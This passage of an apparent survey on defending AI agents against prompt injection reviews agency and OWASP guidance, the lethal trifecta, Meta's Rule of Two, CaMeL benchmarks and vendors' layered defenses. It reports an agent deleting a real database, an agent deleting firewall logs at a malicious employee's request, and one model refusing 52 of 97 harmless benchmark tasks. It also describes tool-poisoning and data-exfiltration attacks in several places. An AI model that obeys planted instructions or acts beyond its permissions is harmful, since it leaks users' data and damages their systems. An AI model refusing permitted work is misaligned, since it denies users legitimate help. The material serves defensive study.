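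Sandboxes for tools would limit the damage from a malicious local server and from many of the command-line flaws in MCP products. Signing each message, another of the NSA's proposals, stops an attacker from altering or replaying it in transit. It doesn't prevent tool poisoning, since a malicious server can sign its own poisoned description. The NSA wants developers to check every tool's output for hidden instructions before passing it on, but it acknowledges that security proxies able to inspect MCP traffic are still immature.

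The remaining controls are routine. Organizations should choose maintained servers, keep an inventory of them, install updates, log every tool call with its exact inputs, and scan their networks for unapproved MCP servers. These steps don't prevent prompt injection, but without them a company may not find out that an agent has leaked anything.

### Six agencies on careful adoption

The broader guidance came first. On April 30, 2026, the NSA (2026) announced that it had joined other agencies in releasing the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which covers agents of every kind. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the national cyber security centers of Britain, Canada and New Zealand also co-wrote it.

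The agencies say that organizations should protect AI systems within their existing security programs, rather than treat AI security as a separate discipline, because these systems run on ordinary hardware and software and communicate over ordinary networks. Their guidance sorts the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behavior, structure (the connections between agents and tools), and accountability.

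In one of its scenarios, which resembles the invoice agent, an organization lets an agent approve purchases and deal with suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs record this as the trusted agent's normal activity.

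In another scenario, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The employee isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, without any planted text. The remedy is to check the requester's permissions, and the agencies add that a human should review any request to delete logs.

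The most restrictive advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is that organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out an agent that pays invoices, though perhaps not one that prepares payments for a clerk to make. The agencies also suggest asking whether the organization could use a simpler tool or drop the task. Many organizations will ignore this advice, and the agencies acknowledge that agents already support critical infrastructure and defense.

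The guidance contains more than a hundred recommended practices, which the agencies don't rank. Some are easy, such as having the designers, and never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. Others are hard, such as having agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. That may be feasible for the software around the model, but OWASP notes that no such mechanism exists yet for language models themselves.

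The agencies want to treat agents as ordinary IT, but they don't believe that ordinary controls are enough. They write that rules designed for people do not always carry over to agents, that tests of agent security are unreliable, and that checking components one at a time misses failures that arise from their interactions. For this last problem they recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering that studies how the parts of a system control one another. A few weeks later, the NSA, writing about MCP, said that agents bring risks that established defenses "do not adequately address".

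### Objections to the lists

The categories overlap. For example, OWASP puts "agent hijacking" under both tool misuse and goal manipulation. Version 1.1 is also inconsistent about supply chain attacks, because it says they don't need a separate entry but then gives them one in a table.

The two lists also classify some of the same incidents differently. In the longer list, two of the supply chain examples are a destructive prompt that an attacker slipped into Amazon's Q coding agent and a Replit coding agent that deleted a real database. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario that launched the shorter list the same month, puts the Amazon case under tool misuse and the Replit case under rogue agents. It also puts the GitHub MCP exploit under poisoned components, although Invariant hadn't tampered with any component.

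This hardly matters to a developer, who uses a checklist to prompt questions and may spend a few extra minutes considering the same attack twice. It matters more to anyone who counts incidents by category and ranks the results, as OWASP did in 2026.

Others object that many of the threats are not specific to agents. Spoofing, repudiation, denial of service and elevation of privilege are four of the six items in STRIDE, and all four reappear in slightly different words among OWASP's seventeen threats. OWASP replies that its threats are either new or "agentic variations" of old ones. Some do differ from the old versions. For example, an agent with a memory can carry a planted instruction into later sessions, which an ordinary web form can't do. In other cases the agent adds little beyond scale. But the objection also supports using known controls, because if the threats are old, many of the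 remedies already exist.

The more serious complaint is that lists name problems without solving them. OWASP provides six "playbooks" of countermeasures. Some countermeasures are concrete, such as running tools in a sandbox that the host destroys after each use, but others restate the problem. Advice to use "goal consistency validation" against goal manipulation is little help to a developer who doesn't know how to validate a goal. Several countermeasures rely on a second model to check the first, but planted text may fool the second model too. The playbook on human reviewers repeats several steps word for word from the one on goal manipulation, including some that have little to do with tired reviewers.

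*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)* similarly criticizes the shorter list for describing risks without providing controls that an auditor could test. OWASP has started to respond. In September, it announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation and would use it to extend its guidance toward enforcing rules while an agent runs.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, thinks the lists lead to the wrong kind of solution. Maccherone told ReversingLabs that security teams who hear "contain the damage" will add more gates and approval steps, although nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance because the agent generates new behavior on every run. Maccherone would give agents more freedom to detect and repair their own failures, with fast feedback in place of controls.

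Feedback works well when a failure is easy to undo, such as a broken test in code. It helps less once an agent has paid a fraudster or published somebody's salary. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells sign-in software, in effect replied in the same outlet that a company can set a model's permissions in advance, even if its behavior is unpredictable, and so limit which records a fooled agent could reach.

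Some of the people and companies that write and fund the lists also sell products meant to address the risks. Palo Alto Networks contributes to the LLM list and advertises that its products cover all ten agentic risks. Zenity supports the project, some of its staff helped write the longer list, and its chief technology officer is on the board that reviewed the shorter one. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, advises readers to keep both his roles in mind.

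OWASP replies that sponsors get no special say in how it runs the project, that it stays neutral between vendors, and that it publishes everything under an open license. The reviewers also include people from the US standards agency NIST and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. More reassuringly, the main advice is to give agents fewer tools and narrower permissions, which a company can do without buying anything. The commercial interest gives more reason to doubt the many further recommendations on monitoring and anomaly detection. Government agencies, which have nothing to sell, also recommend much of this, but they tell readers to use OWASP's lists, so their support is not fully independent.

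### Do lists reduce incidents?

Neither OWASP nor the agencies offer evidence that organizations using these lists have fewer incidents. OWASP does report that its guidance is being used. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services cite or build on its agent guidance, and OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 LLM list in two days. The incident data helped OWASP choose its priorities, but they don't separate organizations that followed its advice from those that didn't, so they can't show whether the advice works.

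OWASP's older web list is the nearest precedent, and it is not very encouraging. Injection had topped it for years before OWASP moved it to third place in 2021. Rapid7's *OWASP Top 10 Deep Dive* (2021) found injection "still very much alive" in web applications, although most of the cases its author saw were milder than before. The list may have contributed to that improvement, but so may the spread of programming tools that handle database queries safely by default. Prompt injection also lacks the dependable fix that SQL injection has, so developers who know about it can limit the damage but can't remove the flaw.

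## The case for limiting what one agent can do

OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model, but developers still have to decide what a fooled agent should be able to do. One answer is to limit which abilities an agent has in combination. Nobody can rule out prompt injection, so an agent that reads strangers' text may eventually follow a stranger's instructions. Those instructions do serious harm only if the agent can also reach something valuable and act on it. Removing one of these abilities can therefore prevent serious harm even if developers can't stop prompt injection itself.

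Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. Even if a filter stopped 99% of attempts, an attacker who sent 100 differently worded emails would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each had the same independent chance of success.

### The lethal trifecta

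Willison's June 2025 post lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker's instructions arrive in the untrusted content, and the stolen data leaves through the external connection. GitHub's MCP server gave the agent in Invariant's demonstration all three. The theft fails if any one of them is missing, regardless of what the model has read.

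The external connection is usually the easiest to remove. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took to the attacker. In one common attack, the planted text told the model to display an image from the attacker's website and to put the stolen data in the image's address. When the chat program loaded the image, it sent that address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

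Vendors can stop data from leaking through images by loading them only from approved sites, but their lists of approved sites may be too broad. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot accepted any address under a Microsoft Teams domain. A researcher found an address there that forwarded requests to other websites, so data could still get out.

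The trifecta covers only theft. An agent that deletes a mailbox or pays a fraudster can do a lot of damage without leaking anything.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of damage. It borrows its name from a rule that the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, use for code that handles untrustworthy input. An agent may have at most two of these properties within a session unless a person, or some other reliable check, supervises it:

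- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means making a lasting change, such as deleting a file or paying a bill. The invoice agent from the discussion of OWASP's threats has all three properties, because it reads strangers' invoices, has access to the company's bank account and makes payments. The rule would require supervision even if the agent had no way to leak data.

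A session lasts as long as the agent keeps the same context, and an agent can swap one property for another partway through. In Meta's example, an agent first researches the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because any text planted on the web pages it read is still in its context.

Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but soon noticed that Meta's diagram labeled every pair of properties "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can still change things and communicate, but only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta changed the label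 to "lower risk".

The rule holds under Ayzenberg's reply, but it now depends heavily on how developers interpret "sensitive". If an agent can post messages under a company's name, for example, the company's account is presumably a sensitive system. On this reading, almost any consequential action requires both B and C. The rule then nearly reduces to a simpler one, that an agent should not take consequential actions unsupervised after reading untrusted text. But a developer who takes B to mean only private data could approve a dangerous agent.

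### One email assistant, eight combinations

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant and works through the three pairs. The other rows in this table follow from the definitions. They use Ayzenberg's broad reading of B, so sending from the user's real account counts as access to a sensitive system.

| Properties | Under the rule | What the assistant can do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
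| None | Allowed | Draft text from what the user types | All help with the mailbox |
| A | Allowed | Summarize messages sent to a public address that holds nothing private | Help with private mail; sending |
| B | Allowed | Search and summarize mail from trusted senders | Help with strangers' mail; sending |
| C | Allowed | Send dictated messages from a test account | Reading mail; use of the real account |
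| A and B | Allowed | Read the whole inbox and draft replies | Sending to new people without a check |
| A and C | Allowed | Read and answer strangers' messages in a test account | Help with real mail |
| B and C | Allowed | Read and answer mail from trusted senders | Help with strangers' mail |
| A, B and C | Needs human approval or another reliable check | Read and answer all mail | Leaving the assistant to work alone |

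The rule allows seven of the eight combinations, but most are of little use to someone who wants help with a full inbox. An inbox is private and contains text from strangers, so a single tool for reading mail normally provides both A and B.

An assistant with A and B is probably the best compromise. Meta would let it email trusted recipients without a check, which seems too permissive. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker might want the assistant to email a coworker asking them to approve a security-sensitive request. Limiting the recipients to colleagues would prevent a leak but not this attack.

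An assistant with B and C is vulnerable in a different way, because a trusted friend may forward a stranger's message that contains planted instructions, or may lose control of their account.

Human approval preserves the most usefulness, but it depends on the reviewer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect reviewing emails to be fairly easy on a desktop computer and much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful user could miss data hidden in invisible characters. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that its rule doesn't suit some of the agents people most want, such as those that work in the background.

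### Six ways to restrict an agent

The Rule of Two specifies which abilities developers should separate, but not how. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, including researchers from Invariant Labs, IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, describe six designs for enforcing the separation in software. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action.

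| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice through a malicious user request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
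| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any tool runs | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

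Suppose a user asks an assistant to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker who plants a malicious file can get that file sent to the accountants, but can't make the assistant read or send anything else.

The researchers applied the designs to ten kinds of application. They expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little from plan-then-execute, because the order of its actions should rarely depend on what an email says. A database agent loses more, since it can no longer look at a result and decide whether it needs another query. The researchers doubt that agents meant to do anything a user asks can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model.

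### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a code-then-execute system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The process goes roughly like this:

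1. A planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It never sees the email.
2. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, has a second model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the planning model can't read it.
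4. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
5. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an untrusted email, so the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too.
6. Before the program sends the reminder, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call. If Bob's address is on the user's list of trusted addresses, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

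If the email contains an order to forward the whole inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything. It could still return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. Willison's 2023 Dual LLM design, on which CaMeL builds, had this flaw. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to catch the switch. They also give the host a record of where the data in each tool call came from, which an ordinary agent lacks.

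The protection has limits. If Bob's address is trusted, an attacker may still be able to alter text that the program takes from an email and sends to Bob. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, and frequent approval requests bring back the problem of tired reviewers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) adds that the system trusts the user's request. A user who pastes in a prompt from a malicious website, like the victim in OX's Windsurf demonstration, would therefore give the attacker's instructions directly to the planning model.

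### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. Some of the data contains planted instructions. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on newer models. They changed AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent passes work to several specialized agents, each of which can run CaMeL separately. They made 949 attack attempts per model in each setup and measured task completion separately, without attacks. The last column is for multi-CaMeL, their extension of CaMeL.

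| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
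| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-4.1 but halved the number of tasks it completed. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by about 13 percentage points with no measurable gain in security, because no attack had worked on it without CaMeL. Claude Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have associated the benchmark with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

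Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that the best models no longer need CaMeL. They point out that the benchmark doesn't include attackers who adapt their text to a particular model, and that such attackers have had some success against every leading model in a large public competition. CaMeL's main advantage is that its restrictions don't depend on the wording of an attack. A new phrase that fools GPT-5.5 might change what the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a step to the program.

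The researchers ran CaMeL without policies, so these results come entirely from fixing the plan in advance. Policies would guard against switched addresses, but they would probably also block more legitimate work or require more approvals.

Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before it saw any data, and sometimes only the data showed that another step was necessary. An ordinary agent can add that step after reading the data. The problem is worse for a request such as "do what this email asks", where the steps come from untrusted text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defenses, found that most of them can't support tasks that depend on context in this way.

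### When several protected agents work together

The attacks that still worked on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exploited the connections between agents. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database that contained planted instructions. The coordinator put the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

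All three agents were running CaMeL, and each had handled its own untrusted data correctly. Multi-CaMeL fixes the problem by sending the instruction and the data separately, much as programmers do to prevent SQL injection. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. However, it inherits a gap in CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss some indirect ways that untrusted data influences a value.

### Later designs and the first products

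Several later systems are designed to make this approach less restrictive or easier to check. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. For example, an organization might require approval from its incident response team before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacked that approval, CaMeL would block the disconnection only when the program reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeLoT checks for the approval in advance and can prompt the planning model to add it if it is missing. However, it may reject some safe programs because it models loops in a simplified way.

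Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict, because they normally look at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in many possible situations, such as when a website shows a cookie notice. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

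An attacker could still influence which part of the plan the agent followed, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". In one attack, the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already included closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Policies are little help here because a click can do almost anything, unlike a tool for sending email, which has a clear purpose.

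*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a smaller drop in task completion when software outside the model enforces the limits. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo, these limits lowered the completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when the researchers simulated a person who granted approvals. Some attacks used the same kind of action as the user's task, so rules about types of action can't easily stop them.

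Microsoft has added a related design, FIDES, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, which labels data and enforces policies based on the labels. Foerster and colleagues explain that its planning model chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program at the start, but that the system hides the tools' outputs from the model. Microsoft announced the Agent Framework version on May 20, 2026, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*. This version gives each piece of content one label for whether it is trusted and another for whether it is private, and the labels follow the content through later tool calls.

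### Why MCP makes this harder

All these designs work best when one developer knows which tools an agent has, but MCP lets users choose their own. A user might connect one server for company documents, another for customers' support tickets and a third for fetching web pages. Together these give the agent all three parts of the trifecta, even though each server's developer may have done nothing wrong. A company can block every route for data to leave its own product, but it can't stop a user from adding a new route through another server. Willison's biggest complaint about MCP is that it relies on users to decide which tools are safe to combine, which they can't do well without understanding the trifecta.

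Invariant Labs (2025), by then part of the security company Snyk, proposed "toxic flow analysis" to find these combinations automatically. The software maps the order in which an agent could use its tools. It records how trustworthy and how sensitive each tool's data is, and whether the tool could send data out. It then looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a public issue, opening a private repository and creating a public pull request, and scores them.

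Invariant argues that a full analysis has to consider every combination of tools. Ten tools have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Checking for the trifecta alone is much simpler, because if all the tools together lack one of the three abilities, every smaller combination lacks it too. But an agent with thirty tools will usually have all three, so a warning based only on this check would appear on almost every machine. Scoring particular sequences could be more useful, though Invariant gives no figures in its announcement for how many real attacks its method finds or how often it raises a false alarm.

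The analysis also depends on labeling tools accurately. A tool that fetches web pages can send private data out as part of a web address, even though it may appear only to bring information in. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of the Rule of Two's properties they have, but a malicious server could make a false declaration, as it can with MCP's existing annotations.

CaMeL has a similar problem with tool descriptions, because its planning model treats them as trusted. The instructions in Invariant's poisoned addition tool could therefore directly reach the model that writes the program. A policy might still block the theft, but only if somebody had written a suitable one for a server the user had just added. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to expand their tool descriptions to specify the exact format of each tool's results, since the planning model writes the program before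 it sees any results. They could do this once for a fixed set of tools, but an MCP user may add a new tool at any time.

A host could avoid part of the problem by tracking data while the agent runs, so that nobody has to approve each combination in advance. Microsoft has built prototypes of this for MCP and for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, with the attack through GitHub's server as one of the scenarios. The host would need to track that an issue came from a stranger and that a repository was private, and it could then block the agent from copying the private content into a public comment. Snyk's *Agent Scan*, the successor to Invariant's scanner, instead inspects the agents and servers installed on a computer and reports toxic flows, but the user still has to decide which server to give up.

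## The AI companies' case for layered defences

Systems like CaMeL work best with a fixed set of tools, but Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also sell agents to people who want to choose their own tools and change the task halfway through. All four companies combine several defences for these products. They train models to resist planted instructions, filter the text that models read, restrict what agents can reach, ask people to confirm risky actions, and monitor what agents do.

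Security engineers call this defense in depth. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the usual argument for it. Fixed restrictions on their own block too much useful work because they can't account for context. A model can use context to judge what to allow, but attackers can still fool it. If a company uses both, the restrictions limit the damage when the model's judgment fails, and the model may recognize attacks that no rule covers.

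### Google's rules and guard models

Google's May 2025 paper sets out three principles: agents must have well-defined human controllers, their powers must have limits, and people must be able to observe their actions and planning. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog responds to the principle about limits with "Really? Thank you so much!"

Under the principle of human control, an agent has to tell its controllers' instructions apart from all other text, and it should ask before it deletes a lot of data or authorizes a large payment. An agent's powers should change with the task, so an agent that can normally delete files would lose that ability while it helps with creative writing. Willison called this a more sophisticated approach to permissions than any he had seen. To make agents observable, developers should log each agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs, and ideally its intermediate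 reasoning.

Google enforces the limits with policy engines, which are ordinary software outside the model. When the model requests an action, the engine intercepts the request and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In one example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user about purchases between $100 and $500. Another rule stops the agent from emailing outsiders after it has read data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves.

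Such rules are predictable and easy to test, but Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that they are hard to write for a large number of possible actions. The rules also don't account for context. When an agent reads a document and then sends an email, a simple rule can't distinguish between delivering a summary the user asked for and stealing the document.

Google therefore adds defences that use models. It trains the main model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore or flag planted instructions. Smaller "guard models" check the main model's input and output for signs of an attack. Another model can examine the agent's plan and estimate how likely it is to lead to a bad outcome. In December 2025, Google described such a design for Chrome, in which a "critic" model monitors the agent that shops or books tickets for the user, according to TechBriefly's *Google uses Gemini "critic" model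 to monitor Chrome agents* (2025).

The principle of human control requires a system to distinguish its controllers' instructions reliably from everything else. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz and Olive (2025) write that current language models don't rigorously separate the two. Google therefore can't fully meet its own principle with such models. On the paper's abstract page, they call the framework "aspirational".

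### Marking and filtering untrusted text

Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) appeared on April 28, four weeks after Invariant's first post on tool poisoning. It recommends a set of defenses called Prompt Shields, checks on every component that goes into an agent, and security basics such as least privilege and regular updates. Microsoft claims that such basics would prevent 98% of reported breaches, but that figure covers breaches of every kind and doesn't show how much the basics help against planted instructions.

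Prompt Shields includes "spotlighting", a method Microsoft researchers introduced in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) for marking untrusted text. A model receives outside text through the same channel as its instructions, and spotlighting helps it tell the two apart. The host alters the outside text in one of three ways, and the developer instructs the model not to obey anything in text altered that way.

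- **Delimiting** puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the text. An attacker who could predict the marker might write a false ending and continue as if outside it.
- **Datamarking** puts a special character between the words, so "forward the inbox" becomes `forward^the^inbox`. A false ending is less useful here because every part of the text carries the mark.
- **Encoding** converts the text into a code such as base64, which looks like a string of random letters and digits. The model has to decode it before it can do anything with it.

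Microsoft (2025) explained in July that the three methods differ in how easy they are to implement, how well they prevent injection, and how much they interfere with the task. For example, a weaker model might make mistakes decoding base64. With all three methods, the model can still follow a command in the marked text, although it is less likely to.

Spotlighting is also much better suited to the results of tools than to their descriptions. A host can reasonably tell a model to ignore every instruction in an email, but not those in a tool description, because the model needs them to use the tool. Microsoft's newer guidance on MCP, *Securing AI agents* (2026), instead advises organizations to treat descriptions like the developer's own instructions and review any change to them.

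Prompt Shields also includes a classifier that Microsoft trained on known injection techniques in several languages. It examines outside text before the agent's model acts on it. If it detects an attack, the application can block the text or respond in another way. When new attacks appear, Microsoft can update the classifier without retraining the agent's model.

OpenAI is more pessimistic about this kind of filter, which it thinks usually misses fully developed attacks. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks that con artists use on people. Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025. A friendly email about a company restructuring asked the reader to look up an employee's details and claimed that the reader's "assistant tool" had full authorization to submit them to a compliance system. The attack worked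 on ChatGPT in half of the tests with a particular user request. To catch it, a filter would have to work out that the compliance system was fake, which OpenAI compares to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

### Sandboxes and other hard limits

In July 2025, Microsoft distinguished between probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail even if the model is fooled. Training, marking and filters are probabilistic. Giving an email assistant no tool for sending mail is a deterministic defense against it sending the inbox to a stranger. Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses where possible, but nobody knows how to guarantee that every planted instruction will be detected.

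Sandboxing is the main deterministic defense for coding agents. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains how it works in Claude Code. When the agent runs a command, the operating system lets the command change only files in the current project folder. The command can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each address against a list and asks the user about new ones. The same restrictions apply to any programs the command starts.

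Both restrictions are necessary because an agent with free access to the network could upload an SSH key, and one that could change any file could alter the system in ways that let it escape the sandbox. Anthropic found in its own use that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before each harmless command. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, says that before the company built a sandbox for Windows, Windows users of its coding agent, Codex, had to either approve nearly every command or let the agent act without restriction.

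OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the current documentation for Codex, describes a similar sandbox with network access off by default. When Codex runs on OpenAI's own machines, software installs what the task needs, then removes any passwords and keys before the agent starts work. Codex searches a stored copy of the web by default, so it is less likely to read a page that an attacker has just changed. If a user turns on automatic review, a second agent judges requests to leave the sandbox. If the review breaks down or takes too long, Codex doesn't carry out the action.

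These sandboxes provide less protection against MCP servers. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, so a sandbox on the user's laptop can't confine it. Anthropic's sandbox software can confine local servers, but *How we contain Claude across products* says the company moved them out of the virtual machine that encloses Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The servers were harder to audit inside the virtual machine and often broke after updates, and some needed access to other programs on the computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs. Codex always asks before calling an MCP tool that its server labels destructive, but a malicious server can omit the label.

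A hard limit also guarantees only what its rule covers. Claude Cowork's proxy let the agent contact Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could include instructions and the attacker's key to an Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests with the credential issued for the session, and concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there.

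### Agents in the browser

Unlike a coding agent, which can often work offline, a browser agent needs the internet. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, can click and type on websites where the user has logged in. OpenAI relies more heavily on training to protect browser agents. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model to attack the browser agent. The attacker writes a planted instruction, tests it on a simulation of the agent, and uses a record of the agent's reasoning and actions to try again. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked.

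In one of those attacks, a malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email during that task and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI released a newly trained version of the agent after finding attacks like this, but it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

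OpenAI therefore also looks for dangerous combinations of a "source", which lets an attacker influence the agent, and a "sink", which is an action that can do harm. A mechanism called Safe Url tries to detect when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to an outsider. It then shows the user the information for approval or blocks the request. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), users can also keep the agent logged out of their accounts, and the agent pauses on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, if the user stops watching the tab.

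People with especially sensitive data can turn on OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, which limits web browsing to stored pages and disables deep research and agent mode. OpenAI says that planted text can still reach the model and lead to wrong answers, and that data may still leak through connected apps. Lockdown Mode is much stricter than Safe Url, but users largely have to give up the agent to use it.

### One poisoned description, layer by layer

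Microsoft's 2026 guidance gives an example of a poisoned tool description in a finance department. The department's agent helps analysts with invoices and connects to a database of approved suppliers, to email, and to an outside company's MCP server that checks bank details. The server was harmless when the team approved it, but a developer later changes the tool's description. Along with formatting advice, the new text contains an instruction to summarize the last thirty unpaid invoices and include the summary in every call to the tool, supposedly to help detect fraud.

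An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the invoices and sends the summary to the server, which returns a normal answer and secretly passes the summary to the attacker. Microsoft reports observing these techniques against a growing range of companies' agents in 2026, but it doesn't name any victims.

The table applies the four companies' defenses to this attack. "Hard" means that the defense works whatever the model does.

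| Layer | What it could catch | What it would pass on | Hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved servers | An unknown server | This server, which the team had approved | Yes |
| Review of changed descriptions | The new text, before the agent reads it | Text that the reviewer takes for formatting advice | The block is; the reviewer's judgment isn't |
| Filter | Commands that resemble known attacks | A command that looks like a fraud check | No |
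| Marking | Commands in the tool's results | The description, which the host doesn't mark | No |
| Trained model | A request that has nothing to do with the question | A request that seems to be part of using the tool | No |
| Permissions | Invoices the analyst isn't allowed to see | Invoices the analyst is allowed to see | Yes |
| List of approved addresses | Data going directly to the attacker | Data going to the approved server | Yes |
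| Check on outgoing data | Recognizable invoice data | A summary worded to look harmless | Only if the rule is fixed |
| Confirmation | The summary, if the analyst sees the whole call and reads it | The summary, if the analyst approves out of habit | The pause is; the analyst's decision isn't |
| Monitoring | An unusual query, perhaps after the data has gone | Activity that resembles normal work | No |

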